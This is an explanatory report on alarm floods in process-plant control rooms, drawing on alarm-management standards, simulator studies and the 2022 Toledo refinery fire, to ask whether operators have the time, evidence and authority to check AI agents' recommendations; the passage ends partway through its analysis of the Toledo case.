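# Can control-room operators check AI recommendations during alarm floods?

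## The control room, its alarms and the operator's role in an upset

An alarm flood is a period in which a plant's alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In refineries, chemical works and similar plants, floods happen mostly during upsets, which are disturbances that the automatic controls cannot handle, so a person must step in. Developers now offer AI agents for use during upsets. These agents use a language or reasoning model to read plant data, diagnose the fault, and propose or take an action. The usual safeguard against a wrong proposal is to have the operator check it first. How well this safeguard works depends on what else the operator is doing at the time, and so on how the plant divides work between machines and people.

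The board operator runs one part of the plant from screens in the control room. Outside operators walk the units, read local gauges and turn the valves that can't be operated from the screens. One board operator's part can be large. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of a 2022 fire that killed two workers in Ohio, describes a console normally staffed by a single board operator. It covered a crude oil distillation unit, a vacuum unit, a naphtha hydrotreater, two gas plants, a fuel gas drum and a flare.

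### The layers of protection

Engineers protect a process plant with layers of safeguards, each needed when the ones before it have failed to control the process.

The first layer of plant control is the control loop, which consists of a sensor, a controller and usually a valve. The controller compares a measured level, flow, temperature or pressure with its setpoint and moves the valve to reduce the difference. Many plants add model predictive control, which coordinates the loops using a mathematical model of the process, and above that an optimiser that chooses setpoints for profit. Alhazmi (2026) points out in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that all these layers depend on the process staying within its design envelope.

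An alarm is a signal, usually a sound and a flashing message, of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), alarms should help operators reduce the demands on the protective equipment that backs up the alarms. HSE asks that every alarm have a defined response and a threshold that leaves the operator time to respond before the condition escalates.

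If the operator does not fix the problem, the safety instrumented system acts. This separate protective equipment trips the plant (automatically shuts it down to a safe state) when a measurement reaches a limit. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a technical paper from the control-equipment maker ABB, places relief valves and rupture disks after this system, then dikes that contain a spill, and finally the emergency response of the plant and the community.

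Which layer can do a given job depends partly on the process safety time, which is the time between the event that starts a dangerous deviation and the hazardous event itself. According to an industry standard quoted by CSB, unburnt fuel in a gas-fired heater can build up to an unacceptable hazard in less than ten seconds after the flame is lost. Nobody can read an alarm, diagnose it and act in that time, so an automatic trip has to do the job. At the Ohio refinery, by contrast, liquid took nearly half an hour to fill the fuel gas drum after an operator opened the valve that let it in. That is enough time for a person to respond, at least when little else is going wrong.

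According to HSE, the typical assumption for a well-designed system is that an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. If a deviation occurs ten times a year and operators miss one in ten, one a year will reach the trip system, which is the most that HSE counts as "low demand" operation. If they miss half, five will reach it. The one-in-two rate is only an illustration, but *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, a conference paper, warns that the safety credit plants claim for operator response may no longer be valid in a flood.

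The credit also depends on independence. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* requires that neither the initiating event nor the action of any other layer impair the protection layer. An AI agent that advises the operator does not obviously meet this requirement, because it uses much the same sensors as the operator and relies on the operator to carry out its advice. It therefore seems more like part of the alarm-and-response layer than a separate layer.

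A plant can have many layers of protection but few that work against a particular hazard. The Ohio refinery's hazard reviews listed its relief valves, safety instrumented systems and alarms as safeguards against a tower overflowing into the fuel gas drum. But the relief valves protected the tower against overpressure and could not stop an overflow, and the safety instrumented systems were downstream of the drum. That left only the alarms and the people responding to them to prevent an overflow into the drum.

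### One fault, many alarms

A distillation column shows how one fault can trigger many alarms. Vapour leaves the top of the column, a condenser turns it back into liquid, and the liquid collects in a tank called the reflux drum. A pump sends part of that liquid back into the column, where it cools and washes the rising vapour, and sends the rest on as product. If the pump stops, both flows stop.

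The first alarm is for the stopped pump. The flows of liquid back to the column and of product both drop, setting off a low-flow alarm for each. Condensed liquid keeps arriving in the drum, so the level rises past its high alarm and then its high-high alarm. The level controller opens its valve fully, but this has no effect because no pump is pushing liquid through it. The top of the column heats up and heavier material rises with the vapour, which sets off a temperature alarm and then one for product quality. If the liquid backs up into the condenser, the column pressure rises and sets off another alarm. The next unit then has a low-feed alarm. The board operator now has nine alarms caused by the failure of one motor, and all of them are accurate.

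*OperAItor* (2026) describes a framework for AI agents that keep a chemical process running through faults. In its benchmark plant, which has 22 alarms, one equipment fault can raise several alarms at once while the controllers are already at their limits, so the right intervention has to address the underlying condition rather than each alarm in turn. In large facilities, a cascade can run to hundreds or thousands of alarms, and the operator then struggles to find the underlying problem, according to *Analyzing Complex Systems with Cascades Using Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks* (2023). *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) notes that the order of the alarms usually follows the path along which the fault spreads, which is one reason software could help with the diagnosis.

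In the column above, the same failed motor causes both a stopped-pump alarm and a high-level alarm, and how hard the fault looks depends on which one the operator responds to first. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, uses a stopped pump as its example of an easy alarm, which the operator handles by restarting the pump or starting the spare. Its example of a hard alarm is a high tank level, which is so complicated to diagnose that an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour.

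Some floods also result from how plants configure their alarms. Engineers set the thresholds for full production, so when a unit slows down or trips, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms all go off together, although nobody needs them any more. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate falls below five. It also says that operators hardly need alarms while the plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail in an upset, when a good one would be most useful.

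### Why the abnormal case falls to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how operators came to be in this position. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that a designer who thinks the operator unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. Once the tasks that can be specified in advance are automated, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

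Operators who take over from automation need skills that fade when automation does the work. Manual control gets clumsier without practice, and people retrieve knowledge of a process well only if they use it often. To diagnose a problem, operators also need a current picture of the plant, which researchers now call situation awareness. They must perceive what is happening, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge mentions that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act immediately after hours of only watching has minimum information to work with. Good automation can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

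Bainbridge's argument about checking bears most directly on AI advice. Designers bring in a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so no person can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job an "impossible task". She proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

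The experiments she cites had mixed results. In one, performance got worse with computer assistance because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Assistance may therefore help most when the workload is heavy, which is also when operators have the least time to check it.

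The line between what designers can and cannot specify is less fixed than this account suggests. The Ohio refinery's project documents describe an interlock, an automatic response that would have closed the feed valve when the tower's level got too high. CSB found that a design review team may have deleted it before anyone installed it. The operators were left with a task that somebody had known how to automate. After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure that defines several abnormal situations in the crude tower and specifies when to shut it down.

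Shutting down whenever things go wrong would relieve the operator of much of this, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. It is often neither in a chemical plant. Alhazmi notes that a shutdown loses production and takes the plant through the shutdown and startup phases, where accidents are concentrated. Alhazmi instead gave abnormal situations to a general-purpose reasoning model, which kept a simulated plant within its safety limits in all 39 test runs, compared with 24 for basic control alone. This result weakens the claim that only people can handle situations that weren't specified in advance. But it does little to help the person who has to check the model's answer, because there is no fixed set of rules to compare it with.

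### Three roles for an agent

An agent can advise, leaving the operator to carry out the action on the control screens. It can prepare an action and carry it out once the operator approves. Or it can announce an action and carry it out after a set delay unless the operator vetoes it. (Alhazmi's agent had none of these roles. It acted with no person in the loop, within a restricted set of actions that software checked.)

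A busy operator will often not respond to the agent during an alarm flood, and the agent's role determines what happens then. Suppose the agent recommends starting the spare reflux pump. If the recommendation is right, an agent that only advises or waits for approval leaves the drum filling, while an agent that acts unless vetoed starts the pump and solves the problem. But if a maintenance crew has shut the spare pump's inlet valve by hand and no sensor shows it, the agent that acts unless vetoed runs the pump dry, while the other two never start it. Requiring approval therefore blocks bad actions when nobody answers, but it also blocks good ones, and the plant's condition keeps changing while the request waits on the screen.

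Each role has drawbacks even when the operator responds. Bainbridge thought that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence for themselves, and that a more reliable device could replace an operator who merely relays a computer's instructions. For agents that ask permission, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An operator with a veto must keep track of what the agent is about to do as well as what the plant is doing.

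### What counts as a meaningful check

In all three roles, the operator has to catch wrong recommendations. A check is meaningful when the operator has the time, independent evidence, understanding and authority to reject a wrong recommendation before it does harm.

Time means time within the process safety time, after the operator's other work, with enough to spare for a different action to take effect.

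Independent evidence is information that does not come through the agent. For example, one level gauge on the fuel gas drum in Ohio is calibrated for a mixture of water and amine, a treating chemical, and misreads the level if the liquid is naphtha. A radar gauge reads correctly for either. When the two disagree by more than ten per cent, the drum probably holds flammable hydrocarbon, and the refinery has since added an alarm for that disagreement. An operator can catch an agent that has relied on the wrong gauge by looking at both, but not by reading only the agent's summary, however carefully it is written. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can see into the loop independently.

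An operator needs to understand both the process and the agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues write that, at each decision, an approver has to assess it as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's goals, earlier steps and present state. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should likewise be able to interpret a system's outputs and override them. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this every time.

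Operators need authority that they can actually use during an upset. CSB recommended that the Ohio refinery give employees clear authority to stop work they consider unsafe, backed by procedures and regular training, with emphasis on alarm floods. It also said employees must understand that the company expects them to use this authority. An operator who is formally allowed to reject the agent's advice, but must answer to management for each lost hour of production, has less authority in practice.

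Pressing "accept" meets none of these conditions by itself. An operator can press it without reading anything, much as acknowledging an alarm silences the sound without changing the process. Bainbridge noticed the same problem with paper logs, which were meant to keep operators attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, makes a similar point that users can keep prompting, reviewing and approving with only superficial attention. Another difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to fail to act without it, instead of looking at the evidence.

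Anyone who has to design or approve such an arrangement can start with the alarm load, because it determines how much time an operator has left for checking. The next questions are how the agent's advice fails and how often people notice when it does. Those figures make it possible to calculate the operator's oversight bandwidth, the number of recommendations that one person can meaningfully check in a given period after other work. The plant needs that number to decide soundly whether the operator, the agent or an automatic trip should have authority at each level of load. It then needs to test those assignments with real operators before anyone relies on them.

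## Measuring the alarm load and the operator's limit

The alarm load on an operator depends on how many alarms arrive and how long each takes to handle. Plants already record the arrivals, but the time per alarm is harder to establish because it varies widely between alarms and few researchers have measured it.

### Counting the alarms

The alarm count should include only new alarms that reach one operator's console. A control system's event log contains much more, including acknowledgements, alarms for other consoles and alarms that the plant has deliberately suppressed. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) lists this kind of miscounting among the common reasons for an excessive reported alarm rate.

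Chattering alarms switch on and off repeatedly, and the usual test is three or more activations within a minute. A single faulty sensor can raise the alarm count to flood level while giving the operator only one problem. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, analysed company alarm data and found that such high-frequency alarms corrupted the performance measurements. It makes sense to report the count both with and without them.

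The next step is to divide the day into ten-minute windows and count the new alarms in each. A flood usually starts when a window has more than ten new alarms and ends when one has fewer than five. VanCamp considers it equally acceptable to count only the windows above ten, which gives shorter floods, so a plant should state which rule it uses. The results to report are the highest count in any window, the length of each flood, and the share of time in flood.

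Here is one hour from an invented log for one console:

| Window starting | New alarms | In flood? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 3 | No |
| 14:10 | 28 | Yes, above ten |
| 14:20 | 24 | Yes |
| 14:30 | 12 | Yes |
| 14:40 | 7 | Yes, not yet below five |
| 14:50 | 4 | No |

Suppose the other 23 hours bring 52 alarms. The day's total is then 130, or 0.9 per ten minutes, which would meet the strictest target for an average. But 71 of the 130 arrived in a single 40-minute flood, with a peak of 28.

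The share of time in flood can mislead in the same way if the reporting period is long. The flood takes up 2.8% of the day, well over the usual target of 1%, but only 0.09% of a 30-day month with no other floods. Since 1% of a month is more than seven hours, a console could have ten floods like this every month and still meet the target, and only the peak count would show the problem.

VanCamp describes a real system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour over a month. That was above the target of 12 but below the 18 at which the site would act, so it might not have raised concern. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that the system was in flood for about 9% of the month and that more than half of its alarms came during that time.

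The gap is wider on ships. *Alarm management volume 2*, from the classification society Lloyd's Register, compares about 2,000 days of data from 11 ships with the process industry's targets. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that some cruise ships in the study had up to 2,600 alarms a day, and that the peak was 4,691 in ten minutes. The daily figure must be an average, since the ten-minute peak alone exceeds it.

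Fixed windows can also miss a short burst. If sixteen alarms arrive between 14:57 and 15:03, eight may fall on each side of the hour, and neither window counts as a flood. A rolling window, which covers the ten minutes up to each new alarm, would catch it.

None of these counts would include an AI agent's recommendations, because the industry would probably class them as prompts, not alarms. A plant could therefore install an agent that gives its operators much more to read without changing its alarm statistics.

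### The benchmarks and their current editions

Most targets come from three documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission with IEC 62682 in 2014. The main figures, as VanCamp and the IChemE Safety Centre report them, are these:

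| Measure, per operator | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1, at most about 2 | All three |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Most alarms in ten minutes during an upset | 20 | EEMUA 191 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Alarms active for more than a day | Under 5 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Alarms active for more than a day | Under 10 | EEMUA 191 |
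| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | All three |

The documents agree on the average alarm rate but differ on the peak. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* quotes the 1999 edition of the EEMUA guide, which called fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset "manageable" and more than 20 "hard to cope with". The EEMUA guide therefore tolerates between 10 and 20 alarms in that period, while the two standards do not. The 1999 edition also described a long-term average of five alarms per ten minutes as likely to demand too much of operators.

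The current, fourth edition of the guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). It has separate tables for the long-term average alarm rate and for alarms in a major process upset, and separate sections on workload in steady and abnormal operation. It classes alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust, and its accident summaries now include the fire at the Ohio refinery. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes the edition as restructured, with terminology that matches the latest standards and new material on remote sites. The EEMUA figures in the table above date from the 2013 edition, so any target written into a contract or safety case should come from the 2024 text.

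### Where the figure of ten comes from

The benchmarks go back to a survey of British plants. In the late 1990s HSE commissioned a consultancy, Bransby Automation, to study how chemical and power companies managed their alarms. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) describes the project as a survey of best practice. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports the results, including that a poor alarm system can cause an operator to miss critical events and that this had contributed to several major accidents. EEMUA based its 1999 guide largely on the survey report, and the committees that wrote the two standards built on that guide.

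A survey of practice can establish how many alarms operators receive and how well they think they cope, but not the alarm rate at which their performance breaks down, because a survey doesn't vary the rate while holding everything else constant. VanCamp, who sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and worked for the control-system vendor Emerson, writes that the targets rest in large part on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that more human-factors research is needed to validate them. Reising, Downs and Bayn later modelled how operators respond to alarms, but the limit a model produces depends on the task times put into it.

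The figure of ten is therefore best understood as a convention among experienced people, and it appears in the definition of a flood only as an example.

Real consoles often exceed the targets. The Abnormal Situation Management consortium, an industry research group, studied 37 consoles and found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and a median of 1.77, according to the magazine Chemical Processing. HSE's study reported five alarms per ten minutes. In one survey the magazine cites, 95% of the consoles had an average monthly peak of 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes.

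The IChemE Safety Centre explains the target of one alarm per ten minutes on average by saying it expects an operator to need about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, take corrective action and see the process start to recover before turning to the next. The limit of ten alarms per ten-minute window seems inconsistent with this, because an operator handling them one at a time would have at most a minute for each. The two figures are compatible if operators in an upset stop treating alarms one at a time, or if most alarms in a flood need very little work. Which of these is true matters a great deal for whether operators have spare time to check AI recommendations.

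### What the experiments measured

The Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to run two studies to check whether the accepted values were correct. Chemical Processing describes both studies.

In the first study, engineering and construction-management students worked on a pipeline simulator in ten-minute sessions with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms. One display listed the alarms by time and coloured them by priority, and the other grouped them by priority. The students spent no longer on each alarm when there were ten than when there was one. With 20 alarms they were significantly slower, though less so with the grouped display, and they neglected low-priority alarms to deal with the high-priority ones.

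The second study used refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for an hour at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. They averaged about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30, alarms began to queue because the operators spent more of their time assessing new ones. Their response to high- and medium-priority alarms stayed about the same, again at the expense of the low-priority ones.

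The professionals also repeated part of the students' test. At ten alarms in ten minutes the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast, so experience mattered mainly under the heavier load. A plant therefore cannot learn how well its operators will handle a flood by watching them on a quiet shift.

The mix of priorities helped the professionals. The students' alarms were spread evenly across three priorities, so ten alarms included about three high-priority ones. The professionals' alarms followed the recommended mix, with 5% at high priority, so 30 alarms included only one or two. Real plants often depart from this mix. In Guy's data, the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard limit. At that level, eight or nine of 30 alarms would be high priority, and postponing the unimportant ones would free much less time.

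Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, report an experiment on response time, acknowledgement time and accuracy. Performance at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from performance at every other rate, and at 20 the time-ordered display differed significantly from the grouped one. They recommend the grouped display and no more than one alarm a minute. That rate matches the benchmark of ten alarms in ten minutes, but it supports the benchmark less than it appears to. Harvey also co-wrote the magazine article about the Louisiana State studies, and the results match the student study so closely that the two may well be the same experiment. The data also show that performance changed somewhere above ten, and a cautious recommendation would naturally be the highest rate tested before performance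 declined.

A third group of researchers, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, measured detection alone in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. Forty-five volunteers, none of them control-room staff, watched a scrolling list of messages from a real power plant. They clicked one of four buttons if the newest message was a target, or a fifth if it was not. When they had time, they also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, a stand-in for the background work of monitoring. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% were targets.

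The volunteers detected targets less well at one message per second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other. The proportion of targets did not significantly affect detection. Stanton and colleagues take this as evidence that removing irrelevant alarms helps only to the extent that it slows the flow. But with nine groups of five people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the finding on proportions is less certain than the finding on speed.

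One message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, about six times the rate at which the professionals on the pipeline simulator ran out of time. Stanton and colleagues also cite a more realistic simulation by Hollywell and Marshall (1994), who concluded that control-room operators were comfortable with the same rate, 15 messages a minute, if they had nothing else to do. People can evidently recognise alarms much faster than they can deal with them, so an operator who can still read out every new alarm in a flood may have become unable to act on them some time earlier.

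### The load formula

These times make it possible to estimate how busy alarms keep an operator. If *n* alarms arrive in a window of *W* seconds and each takes *s* seconds to handle, the load is

*L* = *n* × *s* / *W*

For a ten-minute window, *W* is 600. A load of 0.5 means alarms take up half of the operator's time. At a load of 1 they take up all of it, and above 1 the operator falls behind.

The professionals' handling time rose from 19 to 26 seconds as the rate went from 15 to 30. If it rose in a straight line, the load at each rate was as follows:

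| Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds per alarm | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19 (measured) | 0.48 |
| 20 | 21.3 (interpolated) | 0.71 |
| 25 | 23.7 (interpolated) | 0.99 |
| 30 | 26 (measured) | 1.30 |

The load therefore reaches 1 at about 25 alarms in ten minutes, which fits the observation that a queue formed at 30. An operator who needs 26 seconds per alarm can handle 23 in ten minutes. When 30 arrive, seven are left over every ten minutes, and after an hour more than 40 are waiting.

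The estimate depends on how the researchers timed the responses. If the 26 seconds include time that an alarm spent waiting for attention, the work itself took less time and the limit is higher. It cannot be much higher, because a queue formed at 30 alarms, which implies that each alarm took more than 20 seconds of work. A limit between 25 and 30 alarms is a reasonable reading of the study.

Delays start well before the load reaches 1, because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. If alarms arrive at random and each takes a fixed time *s* to handle, queueing theory gives a long-run average wait of *L* × *s* / (2 × (1 − *L*)). With 24 seconds of work per alarm, the average wait is 12 seconds at a load of 0.5 and 108 seconds at 0.9. Alarms from one fault tend to arrive in bunches, which makes the waits longer.

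In the invented log, the window with 28 alarms has a load of about 1.17. The operator handles 24 of them and carries four into the next window, which brings 24 more. Four are again left over, and the operator catches up only in the third window. The operator therefore has no time to check a diagnosis during the first 20 minutes of the flood, when one may be most valuable.

### Why the real limit is lower

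The simulator figure is close to an upper bound on how many separate alarms an operator can handle, mainly because the participants had no other tasks. During an upset, a board operator also adjusts controllers, radios outside operators, and answers questions from supervisors and neighbouring units. Chemical Processing makes the same point about the studies and adds that any published alarm-rate target should state how much other work it assumes.

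The formula can allow for the operator's other work. If that work takes up a fraction *u* of the operator's time, alarms reach the limit when *L* equals 1 − *u*. When it takes up half the time, the limit falls from about 25 alarms in ten minutes to about 16.

The alarms were also easy. Participants dealt with each in less than half a minute, which leaves little time for diagnosis and none for seeing whether the process recovers. Handling times for real alarms vary much more, as Chemical Engineering's examples of the stopped pump and the high tank level show. When handling times differ, the load is their sum divided by the length of the window. For example, ten alarms in ten minutes is not yet a flood, but if eight take 20 seconds each and two take five minutes each, the total is 760 seconds and the load is 1.27. The two hard alarms are enough to overload the operator, even though the alarm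 rate meets every peak target in the table of benchmarks.

One ship's crew stopped using its alarm system even though the alarm rate would count as comfortable by the simulator study's standard. The Maritime Executive's *New digital systems bring more alarm fatigue for mariners* reports the case, which comes from an earlier Lloyd's Register survey of 15 ships and 65 officers. Alarms on the bridge peaked at 74 an hour, or about 12 in ten minutes, during a situation that demanded a lot of the crew's attention. At 19 seconds each, those alarms would have taken up about 40% of one officer's time. But the crew had abandoned the system altogether, and the researchers thought they had good reason. This is a single case from a different industry, and distrust probably contributed as well as lack of time, because people stop attending to a system that mostly produces false or useless alarms.

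The simulator figure may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a single diagnosis can account for many alarms. In the earlier example, an operator who realises that the reflux pump has stopped can deal with most of the nine alarms at once. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Duncan in which seven alarms appeared together and the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them, and often used only one. Experienced operators appear to pick out a few informative signals, settle on a likely cause and check selected readings.

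An operator who recognises the pattern may manage a flood of 40 alarms, while ten unrelated alarms may be too many, so the alarm count alone does not show whether the load is manageable. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* (Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common measures of alarm performance into seven categories and discusses the field's focus on numbers at the expense of qualitative assessment. Someone designing a check on AI advice can therefore use the alarm rate to identify when the operator certainly has no time to check, but not to confirm that the operator has time.

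That makes a threshold of ten defensible for some purposes. At 19 seconds per alarm, it takes up about a third of the operator's time, which leaves a margin for hard alarms and other work. Chemical Processing considers the published targets conservative for this reason and concludes that experienced operators could probably handle more. But operators already need that margin for diagnosis and control, and a designer who fills it with recommendations to review will take time away from that work.

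### When several alarms arrive together

Besides falling behind, operators can miss an alarm altogether, and nuclear safety analysts have tried to estimate how likely this is. The standard early reference is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a draft written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The handbook covers annunciators, the labelled lights that flash on a control panel when an alarm comes in. Swain and Guttmann treat a single annunciator separately from several at once. For several, they estimate the probability that an operator fails to respond to one picked at random. They drew on plant data, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert opinion, and considered the estimates good enough for comparing designs and for rough comparisons between plants.

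Swain and Guttmann's method for linking one failure to the next is useful for alarm floods. Suppose an operator fails to respond to an alarm with probability *p* when nothing else has gone wrong. If the operator has just missed a related alarm, they put the probability of missing the next one higher, at (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate dependence between the two tasks and (1 + *p*)/2 for high dependence.

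HSE typically assumes one failure in ten, so *p* is 0.1. If the two responses were independent, the operator would miss both alarms once in 100 times. With moderate dependence, the chance of missing the second alarm after missing the first rises to 0.23, and the operator misses both about once in 44 times. With high dependence, it rises to 0.55, and the operator misses both about once in 18 times. Because the same operator is reading both alarms on the same crowded screen, a hazard review that counts them as independent safeguards is likely to overstate the protection.

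Failures also come together because the same conditions affect both tasks. In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling recommends calculating the chance of a double failure separately for each condition and then averaging the results. Suppose that an operator misses one alarm in 100 in calm periods and one in two during floods, and that a fifth of the important alarms come during floods. The overall rate is then about one in nine, close to HSE's assumption. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about one in 86 that the operator misses both of two alarms. Calculating the two conditions separately, and assuming that the alarms are otherwise independent, gives one in 20. Almost all of those double failures happen in floods. A plant that averages its operators' response over a whole year will therefore underestimate how often double failures happen, even if its records are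 correct.

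## What accident investigations show about operators in alarm floods

Simulator studies can show the alarm rate at which operators fall behind, but not what happens to a real plant when they do. Accident investigators can reconstruct that from control-system logs, radio recordings and interviews. For each accident below, we ask whether operators would have had time to check an AI recommendation, whether their screens showed evidence that could expose a wrong one, and whether the same instruments would have misled an agent too. None of the plants had an AI agent, so the answers are inferences from the investigators' findings.

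### Toledo, 2022: how the flood began

The Ohio refinery where two workers died was then BP-Husky's Toledo refinery. CSB counted 3,712 alarms there, all at a single console, between 06:50 and 18:49 on 20 September 2022. That is an average of about 52 every ten minutes, or five times the usual threshold for a flood.

The night shift, which was on duty for the fatal upset, had two board operators instead of the usual one. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other, with six years' experience, had come in to help. During their shift the console received between 24 and 281 alarms every ten minutes. The professionals in the simulator study fell behind at about 25 alarms every ten minutes. By that measure, handling the peak would have taken about 11 people.

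The alarm flood would have been hard to predict from the monthly figures. The console met the usual targets in most months of 2022, and its average rose from 9.5 alarms an hour on the day before the fire to 254.5 on the day of the fire.

Naphtha, a light and flammable liquid, condenses from the top of the crude oil tower and collects in an overhead drum with some water beneath it. That summer the refinery had fitted a new level instrument, on which water spilled into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69% instead of 100%, and nobody had told the operators. The trouble began at about 19:10 the previous evening, when a board operator partly closed the drum's water outlet to send more water to another unit. The water level rose past its high alarm and levelled off at 69%, which seemed to leave plenty of room.

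The water travelled with the naphtha and caused a pressure surge in the heat exchangers of the next unit, the naphtha hydrotreater. By about 07:13 a relief valve there was opening and closing so violently that the pipework shook. At 07:48 outside operators asked for permission to bypass the section. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, approved the bypass at 07:55, but by then a leak had cut off access to the bypass valve. At 08:12 a drain line broke off and released naphtha, which did not ignite. An AI agent that has to wait for approval could also receive it too late to act.

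Operators shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed a neighbouring gas plant, so the naphtha could only go to a storage tank. The crude tower was unstable for the rest of the day. Its pressure exceeded the lowest relief-valve setting at least 11 times, and its high-pressure alarm stayed on for about eight hours. That afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the unit down, or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided against both. One participant summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard what had been agreed.

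### Toledo: the last two hours

At 16:56 a night-shift board operator began cutting the light crude oil in the tower's feed to reduce how much naphtha the tower made. Heavy crude automatically replaced it. The abrupt change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and at first increased naphtha production, because rising temperatures drove a surge of vapour out of the top. The level in the overhead drum rose from 47% to 89% within five minutes.

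| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:39 | The overhead drum's high and high-high level alarms sound |
| 17:41 | A board operator opens the valve that sends naphtha to the bypassed gas plant |
| 17:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the gas plant's tower |
| 18:06 | A board operator temporarily removes both tower alarms from the screen |
| 18:09 | The tower overflows into the fuel gas drum |
| 18:10 | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarms sound |
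| 18:15 | The drum's radar gauge reaches its high-high alarm |
| 18:16 | A board operator radios outside operators to check the drum |
| 18:20 | Naphtha reaches the crude furnace, which gives off black smoke |
| 18:27 | The refinery coordinator orders the refinery shut down |
| 18:32 | Two workers at the drum begin releasing liquid to the ground |
| 18:46 | The vapour cloud ignites and fatally burns both workers |
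| 19:04 | A board operator closes the naphtha valve |

The operators had a good reason for the decision at 17:41, because an overfilled overhead drum could send liquid to a compressor and shut down another unit. The gas plant was out of service, so they thought they could store naphtha in it. They did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the plant's tower. The day shift had also opened a gas line to bypass the plant but left the tower's gas inlet open, so liquid rising in the tower could flow through the bypass into the fuel gas drum.

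The tower's level reading took about 14 minutes to reach 100%. Once the overflow began, naphtha took about seven minutes to fill the six feet of the drum that its gauges could measure. The console received 55 alarms during roughly those seven minutes. One board operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed", with almost everything in manual control. Yet a board operator also told CSB that the evening had seemed a "normal upset" that they could handle.

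The board operator told the outside operators to drain the drum as fast as they could. Several people there believed it held the usual mixture of water and amine, which does not burn. But naphtha was entering at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the highest rate the meter could show, and the closed drain to the flare could remove only about 9,800. The two workers eventually removed a cover from a maintenance valve and drained the liquid onto the ground. Nobody in the control room appears to have known. A configuration error had disabled the control-room alarm for a nearby gas detector, although the detector's reading was still available on the console.

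### Could the Toledo operators have checked a recommendation?

Suppose an agent had recommended opening the naphtha valve at 17:40. The drum's level had just risen from 65% to 89% in under two minutes, and at that pace the drum would have been full in less than another minute. The operator would have had no time to check the recommendation meaningfully before acting.

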